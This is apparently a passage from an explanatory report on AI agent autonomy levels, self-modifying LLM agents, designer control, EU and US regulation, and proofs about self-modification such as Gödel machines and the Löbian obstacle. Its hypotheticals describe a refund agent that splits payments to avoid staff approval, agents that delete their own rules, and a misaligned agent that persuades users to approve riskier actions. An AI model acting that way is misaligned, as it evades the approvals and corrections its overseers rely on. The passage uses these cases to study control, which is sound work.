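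Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile that rates its autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both have autonomy level 3, but Claude scores 3 for both efficacy and generality, while AlphaGo scores 1 for both because it can only affect a game of Go.

### Documents, code and tests

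Reading documentation is the easiest way to assign a level. Staufer and colleagues rated their 30 products from websites, manuals, papers and demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. A second researcher reviewed all 1,350 entries, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They found no public information for 227 entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

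Many products covered a range of levels. Chat assistants mostly fell between L1 and L3, and browser agents at L4 or L5. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents were often at L1 or L2 during design and at L3 to L5 once the agent was running. For these platforms, the team rated the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, so a particular company's agent might rank lower. The ratings also depend on what developers choose to publish.

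Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read code instead, which avoids the cost and danger of running an agent. They examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, and graded each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- the actions it can take
- how far its environment confines it
- how freely its agents interact
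- how often it consults a person
- how well people can observe it

Some grades come almost directly from a setting. If "human_input_mode" is ALWAYS, the agent consults a person after every step, and if it is NEVER, the agent doesn't wait for anyone. Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. One, GPT-Academic, always consulted a person but could run arbitrary code with access to the internet and the computer it ran on.

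Three researchers scored the applications. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.67 for orchestration, or how freely the agents interact, but only 0.30 for actions. It is hard to tell from the code everything an application can do, because developers can add custom tools or a second framework. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, because the range of possible actions probably matters more to risk than any other attribute. The sample of ten applications is also small.

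Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact, and propose a behavioural test called an assisted evaluation. The evaluator sets a success threshold and runs the agent on some tasks without help. If the agent reaches the threshold, its level is L5. Otherwise the evaluator runs it again with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to reach the threshold.

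This test makes an agent's level depend partly on capability, which the scale was supposed to exclude. An agent that never consults anyone is at L5 by definition, even if it fails half its tasks. In the test, it would fail the first round and have no way to use the help offered in later rounds. An evaluator could also raise an agent's level just by lowering the threshold.

### Agents that change after their rating

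All three methods rate an agent as it is at one moment. Suppose the shop's service agent needs staff approval for any refund over €20. After a few weeks, it writes and saves a tool that pays a €40 refund as two payments of €20, because customers rate quick refunds highly. The smaller payments don't need approval, so the staff who approved its larger refunds are now, in effect, observers.

The shop's documentation would still describe the approval rule, and the original code would still contain it. Someone inspecting that code would learn about the new tool only by also reading everything the agent had saved. An evaluator who tested a fresh copy would get the old result, since that copy wouldn't have the tool. Testing the live agent could reveal the problem only if a test case involved a large refund, and the result would hold only until the agent's next relevant change.

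Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that profiles change, for instance when an agent gains tools or memory. They ask "When does one agent become a different agent?" and recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. Most of their examples are changes that developers make, so the developers know when a new assessment is due. But if an agent changes itself, its developers may not know that it needs a new assessment.

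The same difficulty affects autonomy certificates, which Feng and colleagues propose as a use for their levels. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would run its own tests and issue the certificate or ask for a revised version. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

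Certificates could help developers choose agents that work well together. Agents in a system with only L1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a system with only L5 agents might be hard to steer or audit. Certificates could also help developers and companies judge risk. Many companies' safety frameworks treat an agent as more dangerous if it can complete a task such as earning money by itself, but Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that needs one click of approval may be about as risky. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* already uses the five levels to help sort companies' internal agents by risk, with stricter governance for higher levels.

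A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate its certificate, and the developer then has to renew it, though minor updates could go through more quickly. This might work for a product with a new version every few months, but an agent that saves a tool every day could need a new certificate every day. Even a very short tool may not count as a minor update, since the refund-splitting tool might be only ten lines long. A certifier could instead approve the outer loop, so that the certificate stays valid as long as every change passes a fixed check, but the certificate would then be only as reliable as that check.

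### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They collected claims about agents from research, product pages, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. They also considered how these benefits and risks change as people give up more control.

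Some risks, such as false statements, come from the underlying model and exist at every level, though more autonomy can make them worse. For values like efficiency, more autonomy increases both the benefits and the harms. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. Security changes most at the last level, where an agent can create and run new code and so cause breaches that developers did not foresee. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against these risks, so they recommend semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. In support, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America.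 Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect more harm at higher levels of autonomy, but they did not measure how often harm occurs at each level. The missile case is good evidence for human checks where a mistake could be catastrophic, but it has little bearing on an agent working in a sealed test environment.

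Their conclusion also depends on which of two definitions one uses. The same paper's table of levels leaves out "beyond predefined constraints" and puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top. By that standard, most of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected were probably fully autonomous already, including GPT-Academic, which consulted a person at every step. By the definition that includes the phrase, a coding agent confined to a secure container might not count. Other researchers disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* states that none are in operation yet, while Staufer and colleagues rate Perplexity's Comet browser at L4 to L5, and HubSpot's Breeze agents at L5 when events trigger them automatically.

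The main reply, from Feng and colleagues, is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can build a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action. Engineers already make such choices for individual tasks. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) advises them to ask what level of autonomy a task warrants and what verification would justify that level.

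This reply answers the fear that more capable agents must also be more autonomous, but it doesn't show that anyone should build agents at the top level. If autonomy is a choice, developers can also choose to stop short of it, as Mitchell and colleagues want. Feng and colleagues themselves accept that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed environments and in work so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are well aligned and significantly limited. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) locates the danger in the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so an autonomous but narrow system would be less of a concern.

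Self-modification weakens the reply further, because a designer's choice of level lasts only while the agent cannot undo it. The approval step is part of the scaffold, and an agent that can rewrite its scaffold may be able to remove that step or, like the refund agent, work around it. An agent might also gain autonomy without changing any code. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could do this by gradually persuading inattentive users to approve riskier actions.

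## What it means for designers to control an agent that has changed itself

Designer control has to cover an agent's later versions as well as the one its designers released. People often confuse this control with good behaviour by the agent, or with responsibility for any damage it causes.

Suppose the shop's service agent keeps its instructions in a text file that it can edit. In the original file, the designer told it to ask for a photograph before refunding a damaged item. Every night, the agent reviews the day's conversations and ratings and revises the file. After three weeks, it has removed the line about photographs and added "refund damage claims under €30 at once", which nobody at the shop approved.

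### Control, good behaviour and responsibility

The new line could well be an improvement. If checking a photograph costs €4 in staff time, the average small claim is €20 and one claim in 20 is false, then skipping the check saves the shop €4 per claim and loses it an average of €1 to false claims. The agent is behaving well, but the designers didn't control this result, because nothing they built would have prevented the same nightly review from producing "refund anyone who threatens a bad review".

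*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier with a similar problem. It reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs it learned from had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its good record was therefore weak evidence of how it would handle new kinds of picture.

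Control doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In another of their examples, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon is under human control, and the commander is plainly guilty. Similarly, a shop has full control of a dishonest agent if it makes the agent refuse every claim and can keep it doing so.

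Responsibility is separate from control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes deciding who was at fault for past events from deciding what a person ought to do in future. When judging past events, a court can hold designers responsible for harm they could not have prevented. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability, under which people pay for harm without having been at fault, requires only a fairly simple causal connection. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court order to pay compensation would settle who bears the loss but would not make the agent easier to control.

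### Four questions about control

Controlling an agent that can change itself involves limiting what it may change, foreseeing what a change will do, detecting the change afterwards, and correcting it. Designers may be able to do some of these and not others.

Bounding means that every version the agent can reach is one the designers would accept. In the notation of the update rule, if θ₀ is the released version and S is the set of acceptable versions, then θ₁, θ₂ and all later versions must lie in S, whatever tasks and feedback the agent receives. Designers rarely know S exactly, so in practice they restrict what the agent can edit. For example, the agent may edit its instruction file but not the payment system, which blocks any refund over €50.

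A limit on an agent that modifies itself has to lie outside the parts that the agent can change. A sentence in the instruction file that forbids editing the file doesn't prevent the edit, because the model can disregard the sentence and the agent can delete it. A limit can also be enforced as written and still be too loose. For example, a cap of €50 per refund allows 1,000 refunds in a day, for a total of €50,000.

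To foresee a change, designers must predict its effects before it starts to operate. Reading the instruction "refund damage claims under €30 at once" is much easier than predicting that the model will also apply it to late parcels, or that customers will start claiming €29. Designers may be able to forecast the overall result, such as refunds staying below 3 per cent of sales, without being able to predict any single edit. This is weaker foresight, but it may be good enough for a shop.

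Detecting a change means finding out both that it happened and what effect it had. A program that compares yesterday's file with today's will find the new line within seconds. Finding out that the line made the agent worse could take weeks of refund records, and the shop loses money in the meantime. Someone also has to review the changes, and if the agent makes 30 edits a night and each takes five minutes to review, that takes two and a half hours every morning.

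Correction means restoring acceptable behaviour and, where possible, repairing the damage. Rollback, which restores some or all of an agent to an earlier version, quickly brings back the photograph rule. But the ratings that led the agent to drop the rule are still there, so it may drop the rule again the next night unless the designers also change how it learns from ratings. Rollback also doesn't recover refunds the shop has already paid.

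An agent in a sealed test computer may be well bounded even if nobody can foresee what it will do. A complete log lets designers detect a harmful email the agent has sent, but not recall it. The answers also differ between parts of an agent. Weights, for instance, are easier to restore than to interpret. Four separate answers about a particular part are therefore more informative than a single verdict that the agent is in or out of control.

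### Whether self-modification frees the designer from responsibility

Philosophers discussed programs that change their own rules before LLM agents existed. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives three criteria for being an agent. A system must be interactive, meaning it changes state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning it can change state without one; and adaptable, meaning it can change the "transition rules" that govern those changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

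They then define a moral threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The definition leaves out free will, mental states and responsibility, so a program can be a moral agent without being responsible for anything.

From a customer's point of view, the service agent meets all three criteria. It answers messages, starts some work unprompted and treats the same complaint differently three weeks later. The designer can see more, including a fixed procedure that turns ratings into edits. At that level, a new line in the file changes the agent's state but not its rule, and the agent would be adaptable only if it could rewrite the procedure too. A threshold such as "no refund over €30 without evidence of damage" gives designers something precise to monitor, which helps with detection but not with prevention or reversal.

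In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms are not moral agents. She compares them to philosophical zombies, hypothetical beings that are exact physical copies of people but have no experiences. Whether an algorithm is a moral agent has limited bearing on whether its designers control it, because they could control a moral agent and could lose control of something that isn't one.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. They think Floridi and Sanders did not explore this question deeply. They imagine that a table controls each agent, and distinguish unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable tables. They also separate the user's view of an agent from the designer's.

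To the designer, an agent with an unmodifiable table clearly differs from a human being. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that it is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. An agent with a fully modifiable table might learn and have intentions, in specially defined senses of those words, and so meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that even then the designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

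The static refund agent, with its two fixed rules, has an unmodifiable table, and the agent that edits its instruction file has a modifiable one. The table would be fully modifiable if the agent could also rewrite its tools, its review procedure and the code that enforces its permissions. The designer could not excuse the missing photograph rule in any of these cases by pointing out that the agent deleted it. The designer let the agent edit the file, chose ratings as its feedback and released it. These are good reasons to hold the designer responsible, but they do not show that the designer had control, because they would apply just as well if the designer had no way to stop what followed.

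In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues against some philosophers' view that artificial agents can never be responsible themselves, because being designed is like being manipulated. If Gudmunsen is right, a sufficiently sophisticated agent might share the blame for deleting the rule, though this need not reduce the designer's share.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Grodzinsky and colleagues. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the operator is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manual can't describe what a machine will do in this way if the machine changes its own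 rules.

One of Matthias's examples is a learning elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. This creates a "responsibility gap", because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

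Matthias describes a gradual loss of control as programming methods changed. Programmers who write every statement can inspect and correct every detail. Those who use logic-based systems can no longer follow the order in which the program runs, but they can still read its facts and rules. With neural networks, they can only test the system to infer what it has stored. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, removes the boundary between training and use, so mistakes become a normal part of operation. In genetic programming, which imitates evolution, the machine produces the program. Autonomous agents also act out of their makers' sight, so people may learn of a fault only much later.

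An LLM agent that rewrites its instructions combines most of these developments, since it runs on a neural network, learns while in use, writes part of its own program and works unobserved. But its instructions are plain text, which designers can inspect and correct like the rules of an old expert system, so the responsibility gap is narrower for changes to instructions than for changes to weights. Designers can still detect and correct a change much more easily than they can foresee its effects, which depend on how the network responds to each sentence.

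Matthias also infers a lack of control too quickly from unpredictability. The elevator's manufacturer could not predict the wait, but it could have added a fixed rule that sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes. The shop can likewise cap refunds without predicting how the agent will edit itself.

Part of the argument is that society needs learning machines because fixed programs cannot handle tasks like exploring other planets. This is plausible for a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, but much less so for a refund desk. If a static agent would have done the job, the designer chose a less predictable one and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also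 argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap. The worry about unfair blame is more convincing for people with narrower roles, such as an engineer who wrote the review procedure correctly but had no say in how the company used it.

### Tracking reasons and tracing decisions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer an account that links control to responsibility. They developed it for autonomous weapons and extended it to driverless cars. It adapts the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. In this account, a system must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing, to be under "meaningful human control".

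Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, the system would behave differently. These people can include designers and legislators as well as the system's operators.

Suppose the service agent adds the line "refund customers who mention reviews". Customers whose goods are broken often mention reviews, so most refunds go to the right people and ratings rise. To test what the agent is tracking, the designers could submit the same complaint about a cracked lamp twice, once with a threat to post a bad review and once without. If the agent refunds only the complaint with the threat, it is tracking the threat and not the damage, much as the classifier tracked snow.

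Running a test like this only on the day of release would not be enough, because the agent has changed since then. The nightly review would also have to track the shop's reasons, by discarding edits that raise ratings in ways the shop would reject. The review cannot do that if ratings are its only information.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends misuse, but the condition fails because no single person understands both the weapon and their own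 responsibility for it.

The refund agent could easily end up in the same situation. Its supplier's engineers might know about the nightly edits but assume the shop reviews them. The shop's manager might accept responsibility for refunds but believe the agent still follows its original instructions.

The condition requires only that a person be "in the position to understand", so someone who has not read the instruction file but easily could would seem to qualify. This is reasonable if the agent makes one edit a night. If it makes 30, all interacting with hundreds of earlier ones, someone could read every line and still not know what the agent will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think designers must not make it unduly hard for users to check a system. For a self-modifying agent, this would require at least a readable record of its changes.

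They do not consider a person's presence sufficient for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, and neither does a manager who approves 200 edits without reading them. Control also does not always require a person at the moment of action. Designers can instead change a system's surroundings, for example by giving driverless cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. The payment system's €50 cap works similarly.

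Tracking and tracing do not include detection or correction, but both are necessary when an agent changes every night. The people responsible for the agent must be able to prevent bad outcomes, and they cannot do so if they fail to notice changes or cannot reverse them. Tracking also requires a moral judgement about whose reasons are relevant, on which customers, the shop and a consumer regulator may well disagree. The four questions can be answered without settling that dispute, so the answers can establish whether the shop controls its agent but not whether the shop's wishes are right.

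### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the main rules about changes after release apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks the shop's job applicants would be high-risk, but a refund agent normally would not. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

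According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a later change to an AI system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must have assessed the changes beforehand. The description seems to fit an agent that revises its own instructions, even if its weights never change.

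Suppose the hiring agent's provider declares that the agent may move its shortlist cut-off between 60 and 80 points, and tests that range for accuracy and bias. A move from 70 to 74 is then not a substantial modification. If the agent starts awarding points for applicants' hobbies, which is outside the plan, the change is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or purpose. Someone therefore has to work out the effects of every unplanned edit.

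A paper from CERRE, a research centre on regulation, proposes guidance that would treat new agent scaffolding, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, as changes that may alter a system's risks. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input for the series that includes the paper. The paper also describes cases that the present rules leave unclear. For example, a company might retrain a hiring system on the latest 12 months of applications, its staff might lower the shortlist cut-off through settings that the supplier provided, or the supplier might replace the underlying model.

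Providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and they carry it out themselves for every listed high-risk use except biometrics. A provider could therefore list a wide range of future changes and approve its own list. Regulators might challenge the list later, but no outside body has to examine it first.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 43 belongs to a part of the Act that the postponement does not cover, so it seems to have applied formally since August 2026, but until the new dates there are no requirements in force to assess a system against. The regulation's preamble mentions amendments to Article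 43(3) but not to Article 43(4), which contains the rule on substantial modification.

Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppose a company releases a self-modifying hiring agent in November 2027, and the agent rewrites its ranking method in January 2028. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether a change made by the agent itself counts. If it does, the agent could bring its provider under the full rules without the provider knowing. Otherwise, the agent could stay exempt for years while becoming a very different system. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE.

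### Product liability and medical devices

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), people harmed by a defective product, including software, can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses like mistaken refunds. It could apply if an agent that runs a house's heating rewrites its own instructions to save energy and lets the pipes freeze.

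A manufacturer can often avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the "manufacturer's control". This kind of control is closest to the power to correct, and includes carrying out or authorising a modification or simply being able to supply updates. A company that can send the heating agent a new version over the internet may therefore have legal control of it even if it cannot predict what the agent will do.

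When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The directive's preamble adds that manufacturers remain liable for harm from products they designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour. This is much closer to the position of Grodzinsky and colleagues than to that of Matthias. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can restrict this defence. The directive applies to products released after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

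In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
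- an assessment of their benefits and risks

A plan for software that finds tumours on X-rays might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require the company to test each new version on a fixed set of images and reject it if it misses more tumours than the current one. That test is a gate, a check that a change must pass before it takes effect. If the company follows the plan, it can release the new version without another application. The guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically, but it favours specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

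European rules for medical devices that continue to learn are less settled. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is unclear how the AI Act's exception fits with existing medical-device law, and so whether a device needs a new assessment when it changes through its own learning.

| | What the rules decide | Effect of planning a change | If nobody planned the change |
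|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk system needs a new assessment | Exempts predetermined changes in systems that keep learning | New assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Who pays for harm from a defective product | No exemption from liability | The manufacturer may still be liable, especially if it can update the product |
| FDA change control plans | Whether a changed device needs another application | Allows changes that follow the approved plan | The ordinary rules apply and may require a new application |

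### Changes that nobody can list in advance

Adaptive agents fit these rules fairly well because the designer has set the framework. If the hiring agent can choose any whole-number cut-off from 60 to 80 and switch ten optional questions on or off, it has 21 × 2¹⁰, or 21,504, possible configurations. The provider could test a well-chosen sample and give reasons to expect similar results from the rest.

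A self-organising agent that writes its own instructions has far more options. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, sequences of 50 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still too many to list. Small differences in wording can also have large effects. For example, removing "never" from "never reject an applicant for lacking a degree" reverses the instruction.

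A provider that lists only narrow changes will leave out most of the changes that make the agent self-organising. If the agent makes 30 edits a night, the provider would have to check about 900 a month for effects on compliance or purpose. It could instead declare that "the agent may revise its instructions to improve its shortlists". This would cover almost every edit, but the provider could not have assessed changes that nobody had imagined. CERRE notes that exempt changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, which would probably rule out such an open-ended declaration.

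It seems better to specify limits and tests that every change must satisfy. The provider might allow any edit that keeps accuracy above 90 per cent and the difference between men's and women's selection rates below five percentage points. An FDA plan includes a similar protocol, but it also describes the particular modifications. This approach may not qualify for the AI Act's exemption, which covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance". A fixed performance range arguably predetermines the performance but not the changes to the system.

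The tests would also need to compare each version with the one in the initial assessment. Suppose they instead compared it with the previous version and allowed each edit to widen the gap in selection rates by up to one percentage point. The gap could then be 12 points wider after 12 edits that all passed. This is a case of drift, a change in behaviour that builds up over many self-modifications without anyone having approved the result. Comparison with the initial version would catch this, but only for the effects that the provider measures.

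Even a planned change to one AI system can cause problems in others. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses several AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates patients' risks before surgery, and a planned update makes it more accurate for elderly people. But a second system uses its scores to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses them to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Their suppliers validated both with the old scores, so the ward system could become less reliable even though nobody changed it. Similar problems can arise inside a single self-modifying agent when an edit to one skill affects others that depend on it.

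An agent's purpose may be even harder to fix in advance. Suppose a company gives its staff a general-purpose assistant that can plan and use tools, and the assistant starts ranking job applicants as part of a broader task, although nobody deployed it for hiring. Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, since no company has deliberately made the change. The European Union added "Agentic AI" to the Act in 2026, but only under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the bodies that carry out outside assessments.

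## What can be proved about agents that modify themselves

A proof can cover every change to an agent that meets a stated condition, while tests cover only the versions that already exist. This makes proofs attractive when an agent could modify itself in too many ways to list. Researchers have proved several results about self-modifying agents since 2003, but nearly all of them concern idealised agents that maximise a precise utility function. LLM agents fit that description only loosely.

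### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The designer gives the machine two programs and a set of axioms. One program deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the likely behaviour of the environment, the cost of each computation and the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. The machine then repeats these steps:

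1. The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite and builds a proof about it. Every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic.
2. A checking routine examines the latest line to see whether it is a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite at time t gives higher expected utility than not switching.
3. If it is, and time t has not passed, the machine runs the rewrite. This can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.
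4. Otherwise, the search continues.

The condition in step 2 is

u(switch at t) > u(do not switch at t)

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrites it would find later. Suppose the shop's service agent is a Gödel machine with an expected lifetime reward of 1,000, and it finds a rewrite that would raise this to 1,050. If another hour of searching would lead to a rewrite worth 1,200, not switching is worth nearly 1,200, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch now. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal".

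Expected utility also includes everything the new code will do, so one proof covers the later rewrites that the change makes possible. The machine can rewrite any part of its software, even its utility function, if it proves that the new version is better by the standards of the current utility function. In an environment that rewards only pressing a lever as fast as possible, it might delete its proof searcher to save time.

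The target theorem is a very strict requirement, but proving it guarantees only that a change is better according to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms wrongly state that customers never lie about damage, the machine could correctly prove that it should stop asking for photographs. If the utility function counts only star ratings, the machine might prove that it should refund everyone. The optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, since anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms.

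### Why LLM agents do not work this way

Some changes to an LLM agent would be fairly easy to prove worthwhile. If the agent replaces a tool that sorts orders with a faster one that always returns the same list as the old tool, the proof needs to show only that the time saved outweighs any loss from switching. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which the machine doubles the speed of one of its subroutines without having to calculate its exact utility.

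Deleting the instruction to ask for photographs is a much harder case. The proof would have to show how a network with billions of weights responds to future messages without that instruction, and how customers then behave. The designer can write down the weights exactly, but nobody has reliable axioms about customers. Schmidhuber's answer is probabilistic axioms, which can describe a set of possible environments. But if the set is broad, few rewrites will be provably better, and if it is narrow, it may leave out the agent's actual environment.

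The search could also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher divides its time among small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l can get about K⁻ˡ of the total time. With 16 instructions and a program 100 instructions long, the search could take around 10¹²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The method still counts as optimal in a technical sense, because this factor stays the same as the problems get harder. Better theorem provers could find many proofs sooner, but they couldn't supply the missing facts about customers.

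Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

People who build self-modifying agents use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on benchmark scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, also approximate the ideal machine without proofs in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They find that a coding agent's score doesn't always reflect its potential for further self-improvement, so choosing the best-scoring version at each step can lead to worse results later.

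### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever refunds more than €50. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

To see why, suppose the shop had a perfect checker for the €50 limit. Take any program Q that issues no refunds, and write a new program that runs Q and then refunds €1,000. The new program breaks the limit exactly when Q finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any such Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

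Proofs about particular designs are still possible. If every refund passes through a line of code that pays the smaller of €50 and the amount requested, a very short proof shows that no single refund exceeds €50, whatever amount the model requests. The proof also holds for an agent that rewrites its instructions every night, as long as it cannot alter that line or pay customers by another route.

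Designers can also use a gate that doesn't try to decide every case. For example, it could require a proof that each new tool respects the limit, and reject any tool without one. Such a gate would reject some harmless tools but would never admit one that breaks the limit. Schmidhuber also points out that Rice's theorem deals with infinite domains, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in a limited life. A finite problem can still be far too large to check.

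In practice, designers may find it harder to state the property precisely than to prove it. Code can express "no refund over €50" exactly, but not "treat customers fairly".

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

An agent that acts only when it has proved an action safe may want to build a successor with the same rule and the same axioms. It can't examine every action the successor might take, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. The agent cannot prove this guarantee, even though it relies on the same kind of proof for its own actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

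Let T be the agent's proof system, and let □φ mean "T has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system T can prove that its own proofs of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove the statement. For example, suppose φ is the statement "refunding every customer €1,000 is safe". If T could prove that any proof it produced of φ would be reliable, it could also prove φ without using any facts about refunds. A system that could prove its own reliability for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

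The argument depends on a self-referring sentence ψ, which logicians can construct so that, within T, it is equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It can confirm that it has a proof of ψ, which gives □ψ, and so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
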